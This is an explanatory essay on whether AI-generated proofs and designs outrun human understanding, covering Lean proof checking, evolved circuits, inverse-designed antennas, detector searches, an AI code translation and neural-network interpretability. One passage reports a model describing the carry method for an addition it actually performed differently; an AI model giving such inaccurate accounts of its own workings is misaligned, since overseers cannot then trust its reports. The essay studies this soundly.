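# Whether AI can exceed human understanding in mathematics and engineering, and what that means for restricting it

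## What does it mean for something to be beyond human comprehension?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs and engineering designs that can be shown to work before anyone can explain them. The clearest examples are in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that researchers using AI solved hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as about 17 million lines of computer code.

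Some scientists and writers think AI is on the way to producing mathematics and machines that no human can understand. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Arbesman, in *‘Naches’ for our Machines*, suspects that science is gradually approaching advances that humanity as a whole cannot understand.

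Others think this is exaggerated. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier judged in August 2026 that AI was strong at recombining existing ideas but weak at building new theory. If so, experts should usually be able to trace its results back to ideas they already know. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that researchers analyzing an earlier AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis had found many familiar ideas in it. At first glance, though, the November proof struck him as quite different.

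Both camps draw conclusions about restricting AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a stock of partly enriched uranium. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his reasoning that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, and that building better AI has one. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, restricting AI would give up discoveries for a smaller gain in safety.

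Someone can accept that AI will exceed human understanding and still want it to go ahead unrestricted. Physics World (2026) reported that one speaker at a 2026 forum was content for mathematicians to "become priests to oracles" if that was what it took to see the Riemann hypothesis proved.

### Knowing that and knowing why

Adding up the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on gives running totals of 1, 4, 9, 16, which are all square numbers. A computer can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n from 1 to 1,000 by checking each sum. But someone who reads the output won't learn why the totals are squares, or whether the pattern continues at n = 1,001.

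To add one row and one column to a square of dots with k on each side, you need k dots along one edge, k along the other and one for the corner. That makes 2k + 1, which is the next odd number. Each odd number therefore enlarges the square by one step, so the running totals of the odd numbers must be squares however far the sum goes. The same argument works for cubes. Enlarging a cube with k dots on each side to one with k + 1 takes 3k² + 3k + 1 dots, so the running totals of 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on must be cubes.

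The computer run shows that the claim holds, and the square of dots shows why. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, said in youcubed's *Steve Strogatz interview excerpts for website* (2017) that insight is the main thing mathematicians look for in a proof, beyond certainty. He had worried about losing it since at least 2006, when he wrote that mathematicians could increasingly settle what is true without seeing why. Horgan takes up this warning in *The End of Insight*. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and treats human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue.

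Complaints that new mathematical methods get in the way of understanding are older than computers. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Isaac Newton found the algebraic treatment of curves "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea", and thought that people who used symbols instead of geometric pictures could not understand what they were doing. Today many people find the line k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² just as clear as the same fact drawn with dots. So what counts as an explanation depends partly on training, and some things that seem incomprehensible at first are only unfamiliar.

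In engineering, the corresponding distinction is between knowing that something works and knowing why. The Living Library, presenting a book by the neuroscientist and journalist Grace Huckins, describes scientists who use AI predictions they cannot explain to design drug candidates and to help paralysed people speak again. A correct mathematical proof covers every case in its statement even if nobody understands it, whereas tests of a device, like the thousand sums, cover only the conditions that somebody tried. Knowing what happens outside those conditions takes an explanation or more tests.

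### Three grades of incomprehension

"Beyond human comprehension" can mean at least three things, and people in this dispute often slide between them.

- **Not yet understood:** nobody can explain the result now, but ordinary expert work could change that.
- **Beyond practical reach:** understanding the result would take more time or memory than any person or research community has.
- **Beyond reach in principle:** no human could understand the result, whatever time, tools and teaching were available.

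Length alone is poor evidence that a result is beyond practical reach. One person reading 17 million lines at ten seconds each, eight hours every day, would need about sixteen years, but a hundred people could split the work and finish in about two months. More importantly, the first proof found is rarely the shortest. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Riemann proof had shrunk to about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reported that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of its central argument on 2 December. Showing that a result is beyond practical reach means ruling out every short explanation, including those nobody has thought of yet.

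Even many failed attempts to understand a result don't show that it is beyond human comprehension in principle, because people could fail just as often if it were only very hard. That claim has to rest on an argument about human minds, and it has to specify what people can't understand. A patient person can follow any single step of a fully spelled-out proof, but everyone might fail to understand why the steps lead to the conclusion.

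Sorted this way, the disputants' views are closer than they sound. Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps themselves AI, could break the machines' solutions into manageable pieces, so his dystopia contains nothing that is unreachable in principle. Arbesman speaks of profound limits to the human brain, but adds that we may only be approaching things our minds cannot grasp.

What we would lose through a restriction also depends on the grade of incomprehensibility. A rule that held back every result until somebody could explain it would only delay results that are not yet understood, but it would permanently block any that are beyond human understanding in principle.

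### One person's understanding and a community's

Mathematicians often don't fully understand human mathematics either. They have accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2, since the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, believes that no human, living or dead, knows every detail of the proof, as Vice's *Um teórico de números teme que toda a matemática já publicada esteja* reported. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands their own part while nobody understands the whole.

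A community can understand a result that no member fully understands, provided that each part has someone who can explain it and someone sees how the parts fit together. Either condition can fail without the other. Many number theorists could sketch the plan of the Fermat proof but not supply all the details. The reverse happened with a proof that the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked to have checked by computer in 2020. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, no one else knew the area well enough to referee it. A presentation by Lean (2026) records that the team that checked it, led by Johan Commelin, verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

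It is fair to call an AI proof incomprehensible if it has a part or an overall plan that nobody can explain, but not just because no single person has all of it in their head.

Collective understanding can also be partly an illusion. According to Vice, Buzzard worries that a new proof may cite twenty papers, one of them a thousand pages long, and that people accept the long one because a respected senior colleague relied on it, each assuming that someone else has checked it. This worry about human proofs drew Buzzard to checking proofs by computer, well before AI systems were proving anything of note.

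### Written proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out what a trained colleague can fill in. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, points out that a referee then has to judge whether the proof has enough detail, and usually accepts it if the errors are small and fixable. A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a program to check every step, so checking it doesn't depend on a referee's judgement.

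Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. Deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, takes more than 26,000 steps, according to Spektrum. Formalising a one-page textbook proof can take a person days or weeks, even when all the concepts are already in place. Conditions that a mathematician would accept without proof on paper have to be proved, according to lecture notes from MIT. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reported in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or some 2,100 lines per page.

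Those lines are written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. AI systems and their users verified most of the AI proofs of 2026 with it. Two parts of Lean matter here.

The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each logical step. In *Lean*, de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the example of proving that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1, so the proof must supply a k. With k = 1, the kernel computes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and accepts the proof. With k = 2, it gets 5 and rejects it. The check is the same whether k came from a professor or an unreliable AI model, so only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

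*Mathlib* is the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean proofs build on, so nobody has to start from the axioms. According to Spektrum, it has nearly two million lines of code and covers almost all of undergraduate mathematics.

All this gives us very reliable knowledge that a theorem is true. Computational Complexity expresses doubt that formalising proofs adds much beyond certainty.

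### What a passed check certifies

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* shows all three using the theorem 2 = 2. Lean's kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement. It doesn't check whether the statement matches the name or what the author meant.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. With the definition above this is easy, since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. But suppose the programmer drops the 2 and defines n as odd if n = k + 1 for some k, zero or greater. The theorem still reads "if n is odd, then n² is odd", and the kernel still accepts a correct proof of it, because (k + 1)² = (k² + 2k) + 1. Under the new definition, however, every number from 1 upwards counts as odd, so the kernel has certified only that the square of a positive number is positive.

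Checking the proof would not expose this, because the proof contains no mistake. A person has to read the definition or test it on a known case. If Lean also accepts that 4 is odd, the definition is wrong. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could likewise write down a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it without having worked on the real problem. For some famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's maintainers have already confirmed that the formal statement matches the conjecture. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, an expert has to make that comparison. It is unclear whether machines could take over this task. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to supervise AI, suggests that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human.

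Engineers meet the same limit when they formally verify a chip design. The check shows that the design meets the written specification, but somebody still has to make sure the specification describes the chip they need.

A second mismatch can arise when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October 2026 that a successful check may then be no evidence that the written argument is correct, because the Lean version can prove the same theorem in a different way. Their example was OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where they found that the written and Lean versions did not correspond (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The theorem may still be true, but people who study the written proof to understand it are studying an argument that nobody has checked.

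On 12 November 2026, eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard set out on his Xena Project blog what to ask of any AI-generated proof in Lean. In Torres's summary there are four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, that is, does Lean process it without errors?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

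Answering the second question doesn't settle the third, because code can compile with a gap in it. Lean lets an author mark a proof as missing and carry on, or add a false axiom and reason from that. Buzzard recommends a program called the comparator for the last two questions. Lean's documentation for it lists three guarantees: the theorem is the same as a separate reference statement, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts it. These guarantees assume that the kernel is correct or, if the user switches on a second kernel, that at least one of the two is, so independent checkers are useful.

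Jason Rute had raised much the same points in September 2025, in *Checking large AI generated projects*, after an AI system named Gauss formalised a large theorem about prime numbers. These points were more urgent by the time Buzzard wrote, because nobody had yet run the tests for the third and fourth questions on many of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

Programs can answer the last three questions, but the first needs a person who understands the theorem's statement. That is much easier than understanding the proof. A good undergraduate, for example, can learn what the Riemann hypothesis claims. None of the four questions asks why the theorem is true. Turning a correct proof into one that people understand and can reuse is separate work, which the mathematician Terence Tao calls proof digestion.

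## Do working technologies exist that no one can explain?

Yes, and some of them are much older than AI. What remains unexplained varies widely between them. Doctors don't know exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. For an antenna designed by a program, engineers know the physical laws involved and lack only an explanation for its particular shape. Nobody has shown that any of the technologies below is beyond human understanding in principle, and people found part of the explanation for several of them after they were already working.

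### General anaesthetics

*Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* traces research into how anaesthetics work back to William Morton's success with ether in 1846. More than 300 million patients a year now receive general anaesthesia, a figure that *Windows to Consciousness* takes from The Lancet. Doctors learned which drugs work, and at what dose, by giving them to patients and watching what happened.

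Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton noticed that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the stronger it is. They proposed that the drugs dissolve in the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disturb them. *Touch, light, wounding* recounts that in 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same correlation in a firefly protein with no fat around it. The correlation therefore could not show that the drugs acted in fat. *Inhaled Anesthetics* adds that some fat-soluble molecules don't cause anaesthesia, and that mirror-image forms of the same drug differ in their effect on certain receptors (proteins through which nerve cells pick up signals). Mirror images should dissolve in fat equally well, so fat solubility alone can't explain the difference.

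Researchers turned to those receptors. Many anaesthetics act on one called GABA-A, while ketamine blocks a different one called NMDA. Researchers then disagreed about whether anaesthetics have one decisive target or many. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* favours many, because drugs such as propofol bind to a range of receptors and it would be surprising if only one of those bindings mattered. More recent work examines how the effects on single receptors add up to a change in whole brain circuits.

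Researchers now know a good deal about anesthetics, including which receptors many of them bind to. They still don't know which of these bindings matter most, or how such different molecules all cause unconsciousness. This is a clear case of *not yet understood*, and it has lasted for 180 years. A rule that prohibited ether until someone could fully explain it would still prohibit it today.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

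*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit that no person designed. In an experiment at the University of Sussex, a program evolved the circuit by trial and error on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

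This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can time each cycle of the tone. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The program could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, and each of those 100 cells reacts within a few nanoseconds. A cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer than that. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits fixed the wiring of the corner, and the search went like this:

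1. The program generated 50 random strings and loaded each onto the chip in turn.
2. It played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, and scored how much the average output differed between them.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by splicing together pairs of strings, favouring high scorers, and flipping a few bits at random.
4. It repeated the process for 5,000 generations.

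None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. The output was clean by about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He had a program freeze one cell after another at a constant value, and leave it frozen if the circuit still performed. This left 32 cells that he could not freeze. Some of them had no wired path to the output, and one of these was essential even though the signal it computed was not routed anywhere. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

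The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the two tones. He worried that the circuit would also fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips are quite identical, but he only tested moving it to a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

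Thompson's explanation for why the circuit is so hard to follow applies to most of the cases below. Human engineers break a system into parts and limit how the parts can affect each other, because otherwise they could not keep track of it. Ordinary circuits are understandable largely because of these limits. Thompson's search had no such limits, so it could use any effect in the silicon that helped.

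As of his 1997 account, the circuit was *not yet understood*. He knew which cells mattered but not how they kept time. There were only 32 of these cells to study, so there is little reason to call the circuit *beyond practical reach*.

### An antenna in orbit

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas designed by a similar search. The program started from random antenna shapes, simulated how each would perform and kept the ones closest to the target. SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software* reported that the first design took about ten hours. Engineers now call this approach *inverse design*, in which they state the performance they want and a program searches for a structure that gives it.

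Hornby, Lohn and Linden ran two different search programs and had the best antenna from each built. Both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna, which Lohn, Hornby and colleagues identify as a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral). The satellites' planned orbit then changed, which changed the requirements for the antenna. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the engineers needed to make only small changes to their search programs. A new design was ready in less than a month.

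The antenna is much less mysterious than Thompson's circuit. Thompson ran his tests on a real chip, so the search could exploit effects he had not thought of. A search that runs in a simulator can exploit only what the simulator contains. If the finished antenna performs as predicted, known physics probably accounts for it.

An engineer may not have the kind of reason that normally comes with a design, such as "this wire is a quarter of a wavelength long so that it resonates". They can still move a bend in the simulator and see what gets worse. At most, part of the antenna's shape is not yet understood.

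### Radio chips with no template

The same question comes up for chips that handle very high radio frequencies in wireless networks and sensors. An engineer normally starts from a familiar arrangement of elements and adjusts their dimensions until signals pass through as required. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, from Princeton, replaces this with inverse design, in which the engineer specifies how much of a signal arriving at one connection should come out at each of the others, and a program designs a metal structure that does this. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a wider range of structures and circuits in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*.

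*Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) illustrates how such a search works. The antenna's layout is a grid of pixels. A neural network, trained to imitate a slower calculation, predicts how a given pattern will behave between 5 and 8 GHz. A genetic algorithm, the kind of program Thompson used, breeds patterns and scores them using the network's predictions. The patterns must also be symmetric, which leaves fewer to search.

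When Princeton announced the work, Kaushik Sengupta, who led it, said that humans could not really understand the structures, but that the structures could work better. An article in ZME Science warned that such "black-box" designs might fail in unforeseen ways and that errors in them would be harder for engineers to trace.

A chip with a strange metal pattern still obeys the ordinary equations of electromagnetism, and a simulator can calculate the currents and fields at every point, so Sengupta's remark shouldn't be read too strongly. But people can't look at the pattern and say why it works, or sketch a similar one by hand for a different frequency. It is fair to call such patterns *not yet understood*, though some may have no short explanation, and the best account of them may be the full calculation.

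ZME Science's concern is still fair. If the finished chip malfunctions, an engineer working with a grid of pixels has to go back to the simulator, whereas with a familiar template they would know which element to suspect.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

Of the AI designs discussed here, a set of gravitational-wave detectors offers the best evidence on whether people can later understand what an AI has designed, because the physicists involved set out to explain them.

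Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts, which LIGO detects by recombining the two beams. People designed every detector built so far. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) estimates that ten mirrors and beamsplitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, almost none of which anyone has considered.

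There were too many arrangements to try one by one, so Krenn and his two colleagues described a large grid of mirrors, beamsplitters and lasters in which every property is an adjustable number. Setting a mirror's number so that all light passes through it in effect removes the mirror. Choosing a layout therefore means adjusting numbers, up to 187 for a three-by-three grid, which computers are good at.

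Their program, Urania, ran a thousand such adjustments in parallel. A simulator scored each design by dividing the noise in its output by its response to a gravitational wave, so lower scores were better. Urania also removed parts that made no difference. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

For comparison, the researchers took Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO detectors, and tuned more than 50 of its settings for each type of signal, so that a design could beat it only by having a better layout. About 50 designs did. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could therefore detect these events about 4.1 times as far away, across about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space, and should record roughly 69 times as many.

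However, nobody has shown that these designs work outside a simulator, and the search gave some reason for caution. When Urania scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, it often returned useless ones whose sensitivity peaked at exactly those frequencies. The designs that the team first simplified had unacceptable noise from heat in the mirrors, so the team had to optimise them again with longer distances between mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* notes that some beamsplitters would need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%.

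Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". They were too complicated and had no sense of symmetry. The team then stripped three of the best designs down to their working parts and explained them:

- **The all-purpose detector** lights its two arms with two separate 36-watt lasers, where Voyager has a single 152-watt one. Most of the designs that the team examined had this odd layout, which responds to a gravitational wave just as LIGO does. Much of the gain at low frequencies comes from a scheme for cancelling noise that resembles one physicists had already proposed.
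- **The supernova detector** bounces light between two 10-gram mirrors, which are light enough for the light itself to push around. This makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. The team recognised it as a new version of the "optical spring", an effect already studied in LIGO.
- **The detector for merged neutron stars** was the least intuitive. The team managed to explain a simplified version, but the simplification cost half of the sensitivity.

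These results support the view that designs that seem incomprehensible are often just unfamiliar. Most of what the team found in the three detectors was known physics in a new arrangement. For the third detector, though, the version people can follow performs worse than the original, and some of what made the original twice as good is missing from the explanation.

Three designs out of about 50 is also not many. When the paper appeared in Physical Review X in April 2025, Hanks wrote in The Debrief that many of the program's tricks were still baffling. In the same article, Krenn said the task of humans was now "to understand what the machine has done".

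How long it takes to understand a program's answer depends partly on the form of the answer. Krenn's earlier program, MELVIN, designed experiments in quantum physics, and he and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand some of its results. With its successor, THESEUS, they needed almost no time, Scientific American reported. THESEUS was also orders of magnitude faster, so in this case they did not have to choose between speed and clarity.

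Finding detector designs has become much faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. Within hours, they found better designs than an ordinary search found in five days. Work continued with Klimesch's talk *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2026) and *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which applied a group of AI agents to the problem. Unless physicists also get faster at explaining designs, the share of unexplained ones will grow.

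### Readable code and unread code

Some AI systems give their answers as computer programs, which people can at least read. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. This is the same kind of search that Thompson used, but it changes the text of a program instead of the wiring of a circuit.

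One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google said the rule recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The engineers preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because they could read and debug it. Someone who reads the rule knows exactly what it does in every situation, but may still not know why it beats other rules that look just as sensible.

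It also has to be feasible for people to read the code. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, was written mostly in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI translate it into another language, Rust, mainly to get rid of recurring memory errors. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is not an independent account.

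The translation added just over a million lines. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need almost a year to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mostly on checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, instructed to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test in Bun's existing test suite on all six platforms. The suite makes more than a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in.

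By July users and developers had found 19 things that had stopped working, all since fixed. One shows how an error can get past so many tests. A line of code both checked a condition and, as a side effect, updated a list. In Zig the line always runs. The Rust version looks almost the same, but Rust deletes such checks from the version that users receive, so the list was never updated for users, while developers running the test version saw nothing wrong.

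However, the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has used it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy contained it.

Sumner says people can still explain Bun's code, because the translation follows the original almost line by line and anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code. That seems right for a translation, and it makes Bun a mild case of *not yet understood*. Probably nobody has read all of it, but a programmer could explain any given part. An AI-written program of the same size with no human original would be harder to explain, because no team would already know how it was supposed to fit together.

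### Neural networks themselves

Claude, which wrote the Rust code, is harder to explain than anything it wrote. The engineers who train a neural network know its structure, the training procedure and the value of every number in it. But training sets those numbers automatically, and nobody decides what each of the billions in a large language model is for. Developers judge the result by testing it on tasks, much as Thompson judged his circuits.

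Researchers have found complete or nearly complete explanations for very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers "around a clock" with 113 hours. They found that it turns each number into an angle and combines the angles using rules from school trigonometry. They had not programmed this method into the network, but once they found it, a mathematician could follow it easily.

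Researchers have explained only parts of how large models work. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimates the size of the answer while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual method of carrying the one. The researchers said their technique gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model was doing.

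A large model is therefore *not yet understood* as a whole, and a complete account of every number in it may well be *beyond practical reach*. A useful understanding doesn't require a complete account, just as a doctor doesn't need to track every molecule in a patient. No one yet knows whether a much shorter account could be enough to predict what the model will do.

People may be able to understand what they make with a neural network even if they can't explain the network itself. Ruiz-Gonzalez and his colleagues use a network they can't fully explain to suggest detectors, then check each suggestion in the ordinary simulator, which will show whether the network is wrong about a design. The finished detector contains mirrors and lasers but no neural network, so a physicist can study it like any other.

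### How explanations came later

In every case here, people relied on tests on patients, on a chip or in a simulator to find out whether the technology worked. Where an explanation followed, it often came from removing or disabling parts. Thompson froze cells, and the physicists deleted mirrors from their detectors. Researchers who study neural networks similarly switch off parts of them. If the system still works without a part, they can ignore that part and have less to explain.

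This works well when a few parts do most of the job, but badly when many parts each contribute a little. Thompson had this problem even with his tiny circuit. In one corner of the chip, freezing any single cell made so little difference that his automatic test missed it, but by the time the program had frozen all of them, the circuit was noticeably worse. He had to finish by hand, freezing cells and watching the oscilloscope for several minutes each time. Anaesthetics may pose the same problem if each drug acts through many receptors at once. So may large neural networks, which have billions of numbers, compared with the 100 cells in Thompson's circuit.

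## How did proof and understanding come apart in mathematics?

The gap between proof and understanding became obvious in 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. For decades afterwards, the best-known examples of this gap were proofs of problems that split into a huge number of cases. In 2026 AI systems began to prove major theorems using ordinary mathematical arguments, and mathematicians were often sure of a result before they could explain it. An explanation of one result followed within four days, but experts were still working to explain others in late November.

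### Too many cases to read

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The weaker claim that six colours are enough is easier to prove. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose some maps need more than six colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Remove a country with at most five neighbours, and six colours are enough for the rest, because the remaining map is smaller. Then put the country back. Its neighbours use at most five colours, so one of the six is free for it, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs more than six.

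With only four colours, a country's neighbours may already use all of them. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken therefore worked with larger groups of countries, called configurations. They compiled a list of configurations, at least one of which must appear in every map, and used a computer to check that none could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. According to Yu and Jia's *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), the list had 1,936 configurations and the checking took thousands of hours of computer time.

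Mathematicians can follow the plan of the computer proof of the four color theorem, but nobody can check all 1,936 cases by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and be convinced. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have better grounds for trusting a computer, but they come from experience with computers rather than from mathematics. Tymoczko thought that people who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by "proof", though he did not claim that the theorem was false.

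Georges Gonthier weakened the objection in 2005 by having a proof checker verify the whole argument, which left much less software to trust. But this didn't help anyone understand the proof. Another team had cut the list to 633 configurations in the 1990s, but that is still far too many to check by hand.

A more extreme case came in 2016, when Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Each choice limits later ones. If 5 is blue, for example, then 12 or 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but not the numbers up to 7,825.

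A simpler rule, a + b = c, shows how to prove that no colouring works. Try to colour the numbers from 1 to 5, and let a and b be equal if you like:

1. Say 1 is red. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
2. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
3. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must be blue.
4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

Starting with 1 as blue fails in the same way. The Pythagorean proof is also a search for dead ends, but most choices there don't determine the next one, so the computer had to try both colours repeatedly. Yu and Jia report that the record of the search takes up about 200 terabytes and takes a computing cluster about two days to check. Reading 2,000 characters a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need more than half a million years to read it.

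That proof is *beyond practical reach*, but reading it would probably not teach anyone much. It shows that every colouring fails but gives no reason why the limit should be 7,825. Someone may yet find a reason, or there may be no short one.

Yu and Jia expected AI to make such problems more common. They wrote in September 2025 that long human proofs usually have key ideas that an expert can summarise, while machine-generated proofs often have little visible structure and may be hard to shorten. The results of 2026 tested this expectation.

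### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and how fast this maximum grows as points are added. Three points in an equilateral triangle give three such pairs, and a fourth point can bring the total to five. For n points in a suitable square grid, the number of pairs is n to a power slightly above 1, and that power approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the power also approaches 1 for the best possible arrangements.

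OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin soon showed that the power can be at least 1.014114. The best known upper limit is 4/3, so the exact power is still unknown.

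*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a version of the proof rewritten by nine mathematicians, including Sawin, who call it "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". It replaces the whole numbers behind an ordinary grid with larger number systems, and uses work by Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s to build an infinite tower of suitable ones. Number theorists already knew these tools, but were surprised that they settled a question about points on a plane.

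The people who checked the proof were impressed. In Johnson (2026), *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Noga Alon of Princeton calls the solution "spectacular", and Thomas Bloom of Manchester writes that AI is helping people "to more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics". But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought the models' weakness was that they don't understand why they are doing what they do, because they have no broader research programme.

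A formal proof followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes two of the older results. Another team's version makes the same two assumptions but has about 33,000 lines, so the length of a formal proof depends heavily on who writes it.

Mathematicians could also build on the proof almost at once. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion, begun on 21 May, about how large the power could be made. Yu and Jia's fear did not come true in this case, because experts found the structure in the AI proof, shortened the argument and used it.

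### A counterexample without a story

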